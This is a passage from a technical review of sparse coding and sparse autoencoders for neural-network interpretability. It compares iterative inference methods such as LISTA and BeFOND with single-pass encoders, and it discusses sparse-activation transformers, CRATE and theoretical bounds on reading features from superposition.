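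ITDA's reconstruction was similar to or slightly worse than that of SAEs on Pythia models and substantially worse on Gemma-2, while automated interpretability scores were comparable. In ITDA, a coding error can add an unnecessary atom but cannot distort an existing one. But each atom is a complete activation vector, which under the linear model mixes several features, and no later step separates them.

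### A five-step encoder

Nelson and colleagues kept gradient training and replaced the single-pass encoder with five steps of LISTA, the learned version of iterative soft thresholding. Instead of applying a soft threshold, each step keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, so activations can be negative. Using anywhere from three to ten steps did not seem to affect the results much.

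They trained each model several times from different random starts. After pairing the atoms of two dictionaries, they measured the average cosine similarity between paired atoms and the overlap of the supports (the number of units active in both codes divided by the number active in either). They also ran orthogonal matching pursuit with each learned dictionary. Any difference between those codes must come from the dictionaries, so this separates the two sources of disagreement.

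The synthetic inputs had 768 dimensions and no noise, and came from 4,096 true atoms that were either random or clustered. The real inputs were activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2, coded with 4,096 atoms and 40 active units. The table compares one step with five. Both versions use signed activations and a training penalty on overlap among atoms likely to be active together.

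| Data | Steps | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Support overlap, encoder | Support overlap, matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random atoms | 1 | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Synthetic, random atoms | 5 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Synthetic, clustered atoms | 1 | 0.319 | 0.843 | 0.497 | 0.706 |
| Synthetic, clustered atoms | 5 | 0.040 | 0.932 | 0.873 | 0.877 |
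| Pythia-160M | 1 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
| DINOv2 | 1 | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 |
| DINOv2 | 5 | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 |

With random atoms, most of the single-step model's problem was in its codes. Matching pursuit could already compute consistent codes from its dictionaries, with an overlap of 0.913, but the encoder could not. With clustered atoms, the dictionaries were less consistent too. Training with five steps improved them, raising the overlap from 0.706 to 0.877 even though the same algorithm computed the codes in both cases. This is good evidence that a better encoder during training can lead to better atoms. The error of 0.001 with random atoms comes close to the exact reconstruction that Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires.

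On real activations, the five-step encoder also reduced reconstruction error, but agreement between runs fell. The matching-pursuit column shows that the dictionaries themselves had become less consistent. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle is optimization, not the form of the encoder. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* gives some reason to think longer training might help. In SAEs trained on a small arithmetic model, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, while agreement between dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

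Another possibility is that many different dictionaries reconstruct real activations about equally well, and a more flexible encoder can use more of them. The synthetic data were also easier in that almost every active feature had a strength between about 2.6 and 4, while real features can be much weaker. The range was this narrow because each code kept only the 40 largest of 4,096 normally distributed numbers.

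Nelson and colleagues also tested the Pythia features on practical tasks. The five-step encoder preserved the language model's predictions best, with a loss of 3.906 compared with 4.003 for the single-step version. The two versions were nearly equal in accuracy at predicting concepts (0.908 and 0.907). In a test that removes a misleading correlation from a classifier by setting features to zero, the score fell from 0.348 with one step to 0.293 with five, while a plain TopK SAE scored 0.381. Setting a feature to zero may be less meaningful when activations can be negative, which could explain part of TopK's lead. It would not by itself explain the gap between the other two versions, because both have signed activations.

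### BeFOND: a different search and a different learning rule

The most favorable results on a language model come from BeFOND, the encoder-free method of Vafaii and colleagues, which infers the probability r that each atom is present. For atoms of length one and noise with variance one, the log-odds u of these probabilities follow

du/dt = Dᵀx − ½ − (DᵀD − I)r − β(u − u₀)

This closely resembles the locally competitive algorithm, except that the leak pulls the log-odds back toward a reference value u₀ instead of toward zero. The constant ½ is half an atom's squared length, so without competition or prior knowledge, an atom is more likely present than absent when its dot product with the input exceeds ½.

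The reference starts at the atom's usual frequency, which is low for a rare feature. After each outer step of inference, the current log-odds become the new reference, so the method does not keep pulling the code back toward the sparse prior, and the input's influence grows with the number of steps. During training on synthetic data, the number of steps varied randomly between one and ten.

BeFOND then holds the probabilities fixed and moves the dictionary toward D*, the dictionary that best explains the batch given those probabilities. Ordinary gradient descent learns rare features slowly because an atom receives a gradient only when it is active. If one feature occurs in one of every 10 inputs and another in one of every 1,000, an error in the second feature's atom shrinks about 100 times more slowly than the same error in the first's. BeFOND uses the natural gradient, which measures the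 size of an update by how much it changes the model's probability distribution. Vafaii and colleagues prove that all atoms then learn at the same speed if the averages computed from the inferred probabilities match those computed from the reference probabilities. Adam, the optimizer that most SAEs use, removes only part of the difference in speed.

The synthetic tests used SynthSAEBench, a benchmark Chanin co-developed. Its 16,384 features vary widely in frequency and include hierarchies. In one experiment, each method learned 4,096 atoms while the number of input dimensions varied from 256 to 1,536, with fewer dimensions making the features overlap more. Vafaii and colleagues scored the learned atoms with the MCC, applied here to directions instead of codes. BeFOND scored highest at every level of overlap, its score declined only modestly as overlap increased, and it had no dead units. In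 a second experiment, with as many atoms as true features, it was also the best at detecting the rarest quarter of the features.

The experiment in the section on sparse coding that removed interactions between atoms shows that competition contributes to these results. But separately tuned versions with ordinary gradients also had weaker recovery and needed more dictionary updates, so the advantage over SAEs comes from both the search and the learning rule.

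### BeFOND on Gemma-2-2B

Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND and several other methods on 50 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In one test, they trained a classifier on a single feature and averaged its accuracy over 113 tasks. In the other, RAVEL, they changed features to alter one attribute of something, such as the country a city is in, while preserving its other attributes. RAVEL's disentanglement score is the average of success at making the intended change and at preserving the rest. The table gives the results for dictionaries with about 524,000 atoms.

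| Method | Training tokens | Single-feature accuracy | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| SAEs with single-pass encoders | 50 million | 0.774 (Matryoshka BatchTopK) | 0.748 (BatchTopK) |
| Gemma Scope SAE (JumpReLU) | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Mean-field method (iterative) | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

The difference in disentanglement is large, and BeFOND was better at both parts of the task. The difference in single-feature accuracy is 1.5 percentage points. With classifiers that could use five features, the methods performed more similarly, and their ranking on some measures varied with dictionary size.

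A shortage of training data does not seem to explain the SAEs' lower scores. The Gemma Scope SAE scored about the same as the SAEs trained on 50 million tokens, despite having 160 times as much data. BeFOND matched the Gemma Scope SAE's single-feature accuracy after about 6 million tokens. Increasing the dictionary from 16,000 to 524,000 atoms raised BeFOND's single-feature accuracy by 1.8 points, compared with about 0.6 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. But BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same data.

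The mean-field method also infers codes iteratively, using 20 steps per input at evaluation compared with BeFOND's 10. It learns its dictionary with Adam and did worse than the SAEs on both tests. Iterative inference was therefore not enough to beat a single-pass encoder, even when the dictionary was learned from the inferred codes. We cannot determine from this comparison whether BeFOND's advantage came from its search, its learning rule or the combination.

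### Why better inference may not give better features

These methods reduce or remove the amortization gap, which brings training closer to minimizing F, the sparse-coding objective from the section on guarantees. This helps only if the minimum of F is near the true dictionary. The minimum is near it when the data come from a sparse linear model with suitable atoms, and in those conditions iterative methods have repeatedly recovered features better than SAEs. For the parent and child features above, the minimum is at the absorbed dictionary, so removing the gap would not help.

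Nobody knows where the minimum lies for a language model's activations. The results on Pythia and Gemma are consistent with the view that better inference reliably improves reconstruction but only sometimes improves other measures. Vafaii and colleagues likewise conclude from the earlier methods that reconstruction, concept prediction and intervention scores need not improve together.

Training a single-pass encoder on the same Gemma activations with BeFOND's learning rule would help separate the two explanations for BeFOND's success. Vafaii and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Dario Picozzi that corrects a TopK SAE's dictionary updates in a related way and keeps the learned encoder. If SAEs trained this way matched BeFOND, its advantage would be mostly due to how it learns atoms. If they did not, that would be the strongest evidence so far that competition during inference produces better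 features in a language model.

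## Neurons in networks trained for a task

A sparse autoencoder has the same objective as sparse coding and differs mainly in how it computes the code. The hidden neurons of a network trained to classify images or predict text differ from sparse coding in both computation and objective. Some researchers have nevertheless reasoned that because sparse coding yields interpretable units, a network with sparse activations should have interpretable neurons. Glorot and colleagues hoped in 2011 that the zeros in ReLU layers would help disentangle the factors behind the data. Elhage and colleagues listed an L1 penalty on hidden activations as a possible remedy for superposition.

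### What changes besides inference

For a positive coefficient, the derivative of the sparse-coding objective is

−dᵢ·(x − Da) + λ

The residual x − Da already takes the other active atoms into account, so a coefficient stays above zero only if its atom matches something that the others leave unexplained. A network with an L1 penalty on its hidden activations h instead minimizes

task loss(f(h), y) + λ‖h‖₁

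where f is the rest of the network and y is the correct answer. The derivative with respect to one activation is

∂(task loss)/∂hᵢ + λ

A network trained for a task has no decoder, so it has no reconstruction to compare with the input. The derivative of its loss depends on the error in the answer rather than on the residual of the input, as in sparse coding. This derivative also matters only during training, when it changes weights that all inputs share.

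Without a reconstruction term, a sparsity penalty may not favor separate neurons for separate atoms. Suppose every input is d1, d2 or d3 from the four-atom example, and the task is to distinguish d3 from the other two. A single neuron with weights d1 + d2 solves it, because its activation is 1 for d1 and d2 and 0 for d3. Two neurons, one for d1 and one for d2, solve it equally well. In both networks, an input of d1 or d2 produces one active neuron with an activation of 1, so an L1 penalty or a limit on active neurons favors neither network. A reconstruction term would favor the two neurons, because one unit with one atom that has to represent both d1 and d2 leaves, on average, at least half the squared length of each unexplained.

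An L1 penalty on hidden activations can also be lowered without making any more activations zero. Halving a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights halves its penalty but leaves the network's output unchanged. Sparse coding prevents this rescaling by fixing the length of the atoms, while an ordinary network needs weight decay or some other limit. A top-k rule avoids the problem by fixing the number of active neurons. But it selects them by rank, and a neuron's rank does not depend on whether another active neuron responds to the same part of the input. Both methods reduce the number of active neurons without requiring those neurons to explain the input together.

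### Why prediction can favor polysemantic neurons

Before settling on sparse autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues trained language models with sparse activations, including some in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

They explain the result with a model that has a single neuron, which either fires or does not. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D. These features never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. Language models minimize cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct token.

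- If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when it fires. Otherwise it gives the other three tokens a probability of 1/3 each. The loss is zero for a quarter of inputs and ln 3 for the rest, or ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 on average.
- If the neuron fires for A and B, two tokens remain possible whether or not it fires, and the model gives each a probability of 1/2. The loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

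The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss. More generally, when each feature predicts its own token, a neuron that fires on a fraction p of inputs lowers the loss by the entropy of its firing:

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The reduction in loss is largest when p, the fraction of inputs on which the neuron fires, is one half, so a neuron that responds to rare features lowers the loss more if it fires for several of them. Suppose a sparsity limit allows the neuron to fire on one input in 100, and each feature occurs in one input in 1,000. Firing for one feature lowers the loss by 0.008, and firing for ten lowers it by 0.056. The limit therefore restricts how many features the neuron responds to but still allows more than one.

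Squared error gives a different result. If the targets are the four tokens, written as vectors with a single 1, the average squared error is 0.5 whether the neuron fires for A alone or for A and B. If A occurs in 40 percent of inputs and the others in 20 percent each, the monosemantic neuron, which fires for A alone, has the lower error, 0.40 compared with 0.47. Bricken and colleagues conclude that changes to the architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. They trained their autoencoder with squared error, which avoids this particular problem.

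The example has fewer neurons than features. With four neurons, one for each feature, the loss would be zero, and merging two features into one neuron would raise it. A sparse layer with many more neurons might therefore give a different result.

### Language models trained with sparse activations

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained such models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each model had five layers of width 256. They applied a TopK rule after the ReLU in every layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block that contains the hidden neurons. The main model had 8,192 neurons per MLP, of which at most eight could be active for each token.

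The researchers measured interpretability much as O'Neill and colleagues did. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the texts that most strongly activated it, then used the description to sort 20 new examples, 10 of which activated the neuron. The table gives the average accuracy for 100 random neurons from each model.

| Model | Neurons per MLP | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0.500 |
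| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The comparison at equal width shows that most of the improvement came from the TopK rule rather than the extra neurons. Small groups of neurons could also reproduce individual predictions. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons preserved 95 percent of the probability of "eat" when the researchers set all the others to zero. They reached the same level on 14 of 15 further prompts, using a median of 12 neurons.

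These results contradict the broad claim that sparse training cannot yield interpretable neurons, but they do not show that the neurons are fully monosemantic. The descriptions were based on the strongest activations, and the test examples were also skewed toward strong ones, so a second, weaker meaning could easily be missed. The texts may also explain part of the difference from Bricken and colleagues' experience. Children's stories involve relatively few concepts, so 8,192 neurons may come closer to one per feature, which would leave less to gain from merging features.

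Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to reproduce one of the sparse MLPs, and the result fits this explanation. Each dense neuron drew 80 percent of its activity from about 150 of the sparse neurons, including some with unrelated meanings. But the dense MLP was narrower and also had no TopK rule, so the experiment does not separate the effects of width and TopK.

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model to reach the same loss. Across the 35 trained models, the loss was roughly proportional to M^−0.038 · K^−0.015, where M is the relative width and K is the number of active neurons. By this formula, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant.

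Performance suffered more in a more demanding test. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied TopK to the hidden states that pass from one layer to the next, keeping 64 values in all but the last two layers. They trained on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. In a model with 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions, TopK raised perplexity on held-out text from 11.76 to 14.96. It lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 56.3 to 30.5 percent, where guessing gives about 25. The paper describes accuracies as "largely on par", which is true of some other tests but not of ARC-Easy. Doubling the dimensions did not close the gap.

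Takahashi and colleagues found that neurons in their sparse model responded to a narrower range of tokens than neurons in the dense model, and that amplifying one neuron steered the text toward the topic of work. The narrower range is weak evidence that a neuron has a single meaning, because any neuron that is usually zero will respond to fewer tokens.

Researchers have also found small groups of important neurons in models trained in other ways. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most weights forced to zero and activations mildly limited. Their circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss, and the activations passed between layers became sparser too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 100 MLP neurons were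 enough to control subject-verb agreement in ordinary language models. On questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons encoded the intermediate step. "Sparse" here means that few neurons matter for one behavior, and a neuron in such a circuit can still have other meanings in other texts.

This work makes sparse hidden neurons look more promising than they did in 2023, but it does not support the argument from sparse coding. The Sparse Transformer's neurons became interpretable without a reconstruction term or iterative inference, so something else must explain their interpretability.

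The same model shows how a hidden neuron's activation can differ from a sparse-coding coefficient. Each MLP output is exactly a weighted sum of at most eight "value vectors", which are the neurons' outgoing weights. The outputs therefore have the form that dictionary learning assumes. Korznikov and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder on these outputs with the correct number of units and limit of eight active units. The average cosine similarity between a value vector and its closest decoder atom was only 0.465. A transcoder, which receives the MLP's input and learns to predict its output, reached 0.709.

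The MLP's input determines which of its neurons are active, but an autoencoder or a sparse-coding algorithm receives only the MLP's output. If the value vectors included d1, d3 and d4 from the four-atom example, and the neurons for d1 and d3 fired equally, the lasso would reconstruct the output from d1 and d4. That combination gives a lower value of the lasso objective, but the network used d1 and d3. Korznikov and colleagues did not test iterative inference, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the autoencoder's error came from its single-pass encoder.

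### A forward pass as layered thresholding

The layered thresholding theory of Papyan and colleagues offers a more direct connection, because its guarantees apply to a ReLU network's own activations. In their model, each code is itself a sparse sum of atoms from the next dictionary:

x = D₁a₁, a₁ = D₂a₂, …

The guarantee needs sparse codes at every level, as well as weights that match these dictionaries. The sparsity requirement restricts the dictionaries, because a₁ is a sum of atoms from D₂. If a₂ has five non-zero entries and each atom in the sum has seven, a₁ can have up to 35. If the atoms were dense, the codes closer to the input would generally not be sparse.

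The layers must also tolerate one another's errors. Let ε be the error in the estimate that a layer receives. The layer finds the right support if

k < ½(1 + (1/μ)·(c_min/c_max)) − ε/(μ·c_max)

This is the thresholding bound from the section on single-pass encoders with a deduction for the error. The layer then passes on an error of at most

√k · (ε + μ(k − 1)c_max + β)

where β is its threshold. This error is above zero even when the input contains no noise.

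Suppose every dictionary has a coherence of 0.01 and every code has five non-zero entries, all equal to 1. Without noise, the condition for the first layer allows up to 50 non-zeros. With the smallest threshold the guarantee allows, the error bound after this layer is 0.20. The second layer needs a higher threshold to suppress this error, and the bound grows to 1.10. The condition for the third layer then requires the number of non-zeros to be less than a negative number, so no code satisfies it. These are worst-case bounds, and actual errors can be much smaller, but the guarantee covers only two layers.

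Papyan and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic signals, using dictionaries designed to meet its conditions. In a three-layer test without noise, thresholding found every support, but its errors generally increased with depth, while basis pursuit at each layer recovered the codes exactly. In a five-layer test with a wider spread of coefficients, thresholding failed to find the supports. The signals in the three-layer test had 21,600 dimensions and the successive codes had 3,600, 600 and 100 entries, so the dictionaries were far from overcomplete and the test did not include superposition.

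These experiments do not show that trained networks meet the conditions, and the theory gives little reason to expect it. Papyan and colleagues define a training problem in which the codes must satisfy x = D₁a₁ and so on, and the deepest code must be useful for predicting labels. They point out that replacing the exact codes with thresholding turns this problem into ordinary training of a convolutional network. But this also removes the requirement that the codes reconstruct anything, so training can lower its loss with weights that are not the dictionaries of any sparse model.

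### Transformers built from sparse-coding steps

Another approach is to build sparse coding into the network. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, designed a transformer called CRATE, whose layers imitate steps of an optimization algorithm. The objective is lower when a few low-dimensional subspaces can represent the tokens compactly, when the tokens remain spread out overall, and when their vectors have few non-zero entries. In each layer, an attention step is meant to compress the tokens. A step of iterative soft thresholding (ISTA) then replaces the usual MLP:

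z′ = ReLU(z + ηDᵀ(z − Dz) − ηλ)

The vector z serves both as the input to explain and as the first guess at its own code. Multiplying out gives

z′ = ReLU((I + ηDᵀ − ηDᵀD)z − ηλ)

This is a single matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, so each unit still depends on one projection of z. The derivation also assumes a square dictionary with nearly orthogonal atoms, which hardly compete, and this is the only case in which sparse coding needs no iteration. Each layer has its own dictionary, so the next layer starts a new problem instead of refining the previous layer's solution.

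Yu and colleagues train the network to classify images with a cross-entropy loss. In the longer version of their work, *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction: Compression Is All There Is?* (2023), they acknowledge that the derivation treats the subspaces and dictionaries as known, while in practice they are learned by backpropagation. Whether the trained layers still lower the sparse rate reduction objective is therefore an empirical question.

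Yu and colleagues measured compression and the share of non-zero entries after each layer, averaging over 1,000 ImageNet samples. Both usually improved from layer to layer, more clearly after training. The network's accuracy was 70.8 percent, against 72.4 percent for a standard vision transformer of similar size. The 2026 textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* also reports that each layer improves both measures. But neither measure shows whether Dz′ is still close to z, and a code can become sparser by losing information about its input.

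Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, trained CRATE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images, and measured the whole objective, including the term that keeps tokens spread out. Before training, the objective fell through the first nine layers and then rose, and training made it worse at nearly every layer.

They also found a flaw in the derivation of the attention step. The derivation approximates a gradient with the first two terms of a series, then drops the first-order term. In a test with attention alone, the step increased the quantity it was supposed to reduce. Hu and colleagues could improve classification by adding the objective to the training loss. The two studies used different images and measures, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but the later one shows that a network built from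 optimization steps does not necessarily carry out that optimization after training.

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, used a version of CRATE that is closer to sparse coding. It predicts text, has four times as many atoms as dimensions, and runs two ISTA steps in each layer, starting from a code of zero. In the second step, active atoms can suppress one another. The layer outputs Da, but the training loss still does not require Da to match the input.

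They compared its neurons with those of GPT-2 models of matching width and depth. A language model wrote an explanation of each neuron and used it to predict the neuron's activations. The scores in the table are correlations between predicted and actual activations, multiplied by 100. One test used randomly chosen text, and the other, following Bricken and colleagues, used shorter excerpts.

| Layers | CRATE, random text | GPT-2, random text | CRATE, short excerpts | GPT-2, short excerpts |
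|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 6.95 | 1.95 | 11.35 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 8.43 | 1.37 | 11.23 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 6.36 | 3.14 | 10.4 | 8.52 |
| 12 | 5.12 | 2.67 | 8.88 | 8.65 |

CRATE scored higher than GPT-2 with two or more layers, but all the correlations are low, and its lead on short excerpts nearly disappears at 12 layers. Training a sparse autoencoder on each model's activations raised the short-excerpt score by 34.8 points for CRATE and 38.1 points for GPT-2. On longer excerpts, however, the autoencoder lowered CRATE's score. Bai and Ma report that CRATE predicted text less well than GPT-2. The two models differ in their attention blocks, skip connections and number of parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of competition between atoms. A version of CRATE with one ISTA step instead of two would be a better control.

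### Could several layers carry out the search together?

A single ReLU layer cannot perform iterative inference, but a stack of layers could, as Gregor and LeCun's unrolled encoder shows. Each layer needs the original input as well as the current code, and skip connections can supply the input by carrying it past earlier layers. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) explains that any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps has an equivalent feedforward network, with one set of layers for each step. It cites Liao and Poggio, who showed that residual networks, a common type of deep network with skip connections, are equivalent to recurrent ones if certain layers share their weights. Networks trained with this restriction performed about as well as those without it.

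Deep networks can perform iterative inference, but that does not establish that training leads them to do so. To carry out ISTA across its layers, a network needs the same dictionary in every layer, both to read the input and to set the interactions between atoms. Each layer also needs one neuron per atom to hold that atom's coefficient, and a layer in superposition has too few neurons for this. A network might use some less direct scheme, but the task loss does not specifically reward one. Gregor and LeCun, by contrast, trained their encoder with the optimal codes as targets.

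Experimenters could look for signs of such a search. Changing the input so that one feature explains more of it should lower the activations of overlapping features in later layers, by amounts that depend on the overlap. The activations should also approach the lasso solution for some fixed dictionary as depth increases. Even if a network passed both tests, only the last layer of the stack would hold the inferred coefficients. Neurons in the earlier layers would hold intermediate values, such as the 0.25 that ISTA first assigned to d4 before reducing it to zero.

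### Evidence from visual cortex

Sparse coding began as a model of the visual cortex, where circuits are recurrent, so its success there doesn't necessarily support sparse activations in feedforward artificial networks. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte review evidence that cortical neurons connect in loops within and between areas, that the timing of their responses reflects these loops, and that disrupting an area when feedback arrives impairs perception. A recurrent circuit can compute for longer on a difficult image, as iterative inference can, while a feedforward network always takes the same number of steps. But recurrence alone is not evidence of sparse coding. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte note that it may mainly serve other functions, such as attention or adjusting the overall strength of responses, and that feedforward networks predicted neural activity better than the alternatives available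 at the time of their review.

A cortical neuron's response often depends on context, including patterns that would not activate the neuron on their own. Competition between atoms can produce such effects. In the four-atom example with λ = 0.1, the input (1, 0, 0) gives d1 a coefficient of 0.9. Changing the input to (1, 0, 1) adds a component orthogonal to d1, but the coefficient falls to 0.19 because d4 now explains most of the input. A ReLU unit with weights d1 and a threshold of 0.1 outputs 0.9 in both cases. So when sparse-coding dynamics reproduce a context effect seen in cortex, the match supports a model with interactions between neurons over a single feedforward unit.

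## The argument that a weaker encoder is the right one

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues worried that iterative methods might be "too strong", because they could recover features that the language model itself cannot access. A sparse autoencoder's encoder resembles the model's MLP layers, so they expected the two to be about equally good at recovering features from superposition. On this view, the encoder is right to leave out features that the model also misses, even though the comparisons so far have counted any difference from the best available code as the encoder's error.

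Bricken and colleagues added that exact compressed sensing is NP-hard, and that a neural network is certainly not solving an NP-hard problem. But the lasso and matching pursuit don't solve the exact problem either, and both run in polynomial time. The classical methods that Bricken and colleagues tried also relax the problem or search greedily. The argument for a weaker encoder therefore rests on the encoder's resemblance to the model.

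For the resemblance to matter, it must also be true that a feature is accessible to the model only if some component can read it from the activations in one step, using one linear projection followed by a nonlinearity. The autoencoder must learn the same projections as the model, and the researcher must want to know what the model reads rather than what its activations contain.

### Causes present and quantities used

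The four-atom example shows how these two aims can conflict. The input (1, 0.3, 0) is made from d1 and d2. The lasso gives d4 a coefficient of zero, but the tied ReLU encoder gives it an activation of 0.5, which is wrong as an estimate of the causes present in the input.

Suppose the next layer has a neuron with weights d4 and a bias of −0.1. This neuron also outputs 0.5. If the neuron raises the probability of some word, it will do so on this input, even though d4 played no part in producing the input. The encoder predicts this effect, unlike the lasso coefficient. The amortization gap is irrelevant here to someone who wants to know which quantities the network uses later.

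But the encoder is right only because the neuron has the same weights. If the neuron instead read only the third dimension, its output would be zero, and the encoder's 0.5 would describe neither the causes nor the network. We cannot tell from the encoder's form which case holds.

Training does not settle the question either. Bricken and colleagues trained the autoencoder only to reconstruct activations sparsely, and left out the features' effects on the model's output so they could use those effects as a check afterwards. Their largest autoencoder had 256 times as many units as the layer had neurons, so although each unit resembles a neuron, the encoder can read far more directions than a layer of the model's own size.

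### What counts as access

Elhage and colleagues, whom Garg and colleagues quote, give a common reason for caring about linear readability. If a layer represents a feature linearly, a neuron in the next layer can select it, which the model could not do "in a single step" if the representation were non-linear.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show that a network can't necessarily compute with a feature just because the feature is linearly separable. A feature is linearly separable if some threshold on one projection divides the inputs that contain it from those that don't, even if the margin between the two groups is arbitrarily small. They prove that for some pairs of separable features, no MLP layer can make their logical AND linearly separable. They therefore use a stricter definition, and later layers can combine features that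 meet it. This definition is essentially what Garg and colleagues later called linear accessibility. An SAE encoder is trained to lower an average error, so it may detect a feature that doesn't meet this definition.

It also matters which component reads the activations. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, no further MLP layer reads the activations they decomposed, and a linear map turns them into scores for the next token. In deeper models, attention heads also read activations, and they compare positions by multiplying pairs of projections. Many current models, including Gemma 2, have gated MLPs, in which each hidden neuron multiplies two projections of its input. All these components begin with linear projections, but they don't always compute a function of a single projection.

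### Combining several reads

Even a plain ReLU MLP computes more than an SAE encoder. The encoder corresponds to the MLP's first matrix and nonlinearity, but the MLP also has a second matrix, which combines the neurons' activations before they reach any later component.

This is enough to solve the problem that d4 posed for a single ReLU unit, which could not stay off for d1 and d3 and still detect d4 when it was weak. Two neurons can:

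h₁ = ReLU(x₁/0.6)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁/0.6 − x₃/0.8)

Since d4 is (0.6, 0, 0.8), x₁/0.6 and x₃/0.8 are two estimates of how much d4 the input could contain. For inputs without negative entries, h₁ − h₂ is the smaller of the two. It is zero for d1 + 0.3·d2, zero for d3 alone and 0.3 for 0.3·d4. For any non-negative combination of the four atoms, it equals the coefficient that the non-negative lasso gives d4 as λ approaches zero. One MLP layer can therefore do this explaining away exactly. Larger dictionaries would need many more neurons, and training might not find such weights, but such a layer is not limited to what an SAE encoder can compute.

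O'Neill and colleagues reply differently to Bricken and colleagues, calling the restriction to simple encoders overly restrictive because a transformer's activations result from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. This is a good reason to expect the causes present in an activation vector to be hard to infer. But the worry about overly strong methods is about how the network reads activations, not how it produces them. A long computation could still produce features that the next layer reads with single projections. The same limitation applies to their finding that features from a two-layer encoder were easier to interpret, since they scored features by the text that activates them, not by what the model does with them.

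### How much stronger is iterative inference?

The size of the region that worried Bricken and colleagues can be estimated for random data. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many dimensions a single layer of threshold units needs to read features from superposition. In their model, the atoms are random, and a random k of the m features are active, each with strength one.

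As in the earlier calculation for tied encoders, the interference at each unit has a standard deviation of about √(k/d) in d dimensions. Let L₁ = √(2 ln k) and L₀ = √(2 ln(m − k)). These are approximately the largest values, in standard deviations, that the interference reaches among the k active and the m − k inactive features. The weakest reading of an active feature is then about 1 − L₁√(k/d), and the strongest reading of an inactive one is about L₀√(k/d). A threshold fits between them if

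d > k(L₁ + L₀)²

The table applies this and two related formulas to the earlier example of a million features with 100 active.

| Task | Method | Dimensions needed | With m = 1,000,000 and k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify every active feature | Lasso | kL₀² | About 2,800 |
| Identify every active feature | One threshold layer | k(L₁ + L₀)² | About 6,900 |
| Compute the AND of every pair of features | One threshold layer | k(3L₁ + L₀)² | About 20,600 |

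The formulas are exact only in the limit of large k and m/k. With Li and colleagues' finite-size values for L₁ and L₀, the two figures for threshold layers fall to about 5,000 and 13,800. A typical width of 4,096 still lies between the lasso's requirement and the threshold layer's, so there is a range of widths in which an iterative method identifies features that one layer cannot read reliably.

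Reading reliably here means making no errors. At a width of 4,096, the rough calculation in the section on single-pass encoders gave about seven errors per input, so most features would still be readable most of the time. The difference between the methods also shrinks when ln m is much larger than ln k, because L₀ then dominates both formulas. The difference is much larger for the worst-case combinations of features that give the lower bound of Garg and colleagues.

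In the last row of the table, a network that computes ANDs directly from the superposed features needs about three times as many dimensions as one that only identifies the features. The smaller number is enough if the network first identifies the features and then computes exact ANDs from the result. Several layers together can therefore use features in ways that a single step cannot.

### Computation in superposition

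Hänni and colleagues constructed a way to compute ANDs with fewer neurons when the inputs are very sparse. Each ReLU neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two features in its subset are present. A later component detects whether two particular features are both present by averaging the activations of the neurons connected to both. Other features sometimes activate these neurons too, but averaging keeps the error small.

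No neuron in this construction represents a single pair, and the quantity that the network uses exists only in the average. The number of neurons needed grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that for a million features the relevant term, the eighth power of the logarithm, is about 25 billion. The result shows what is possible in principle and does not estimate what a real layer does.

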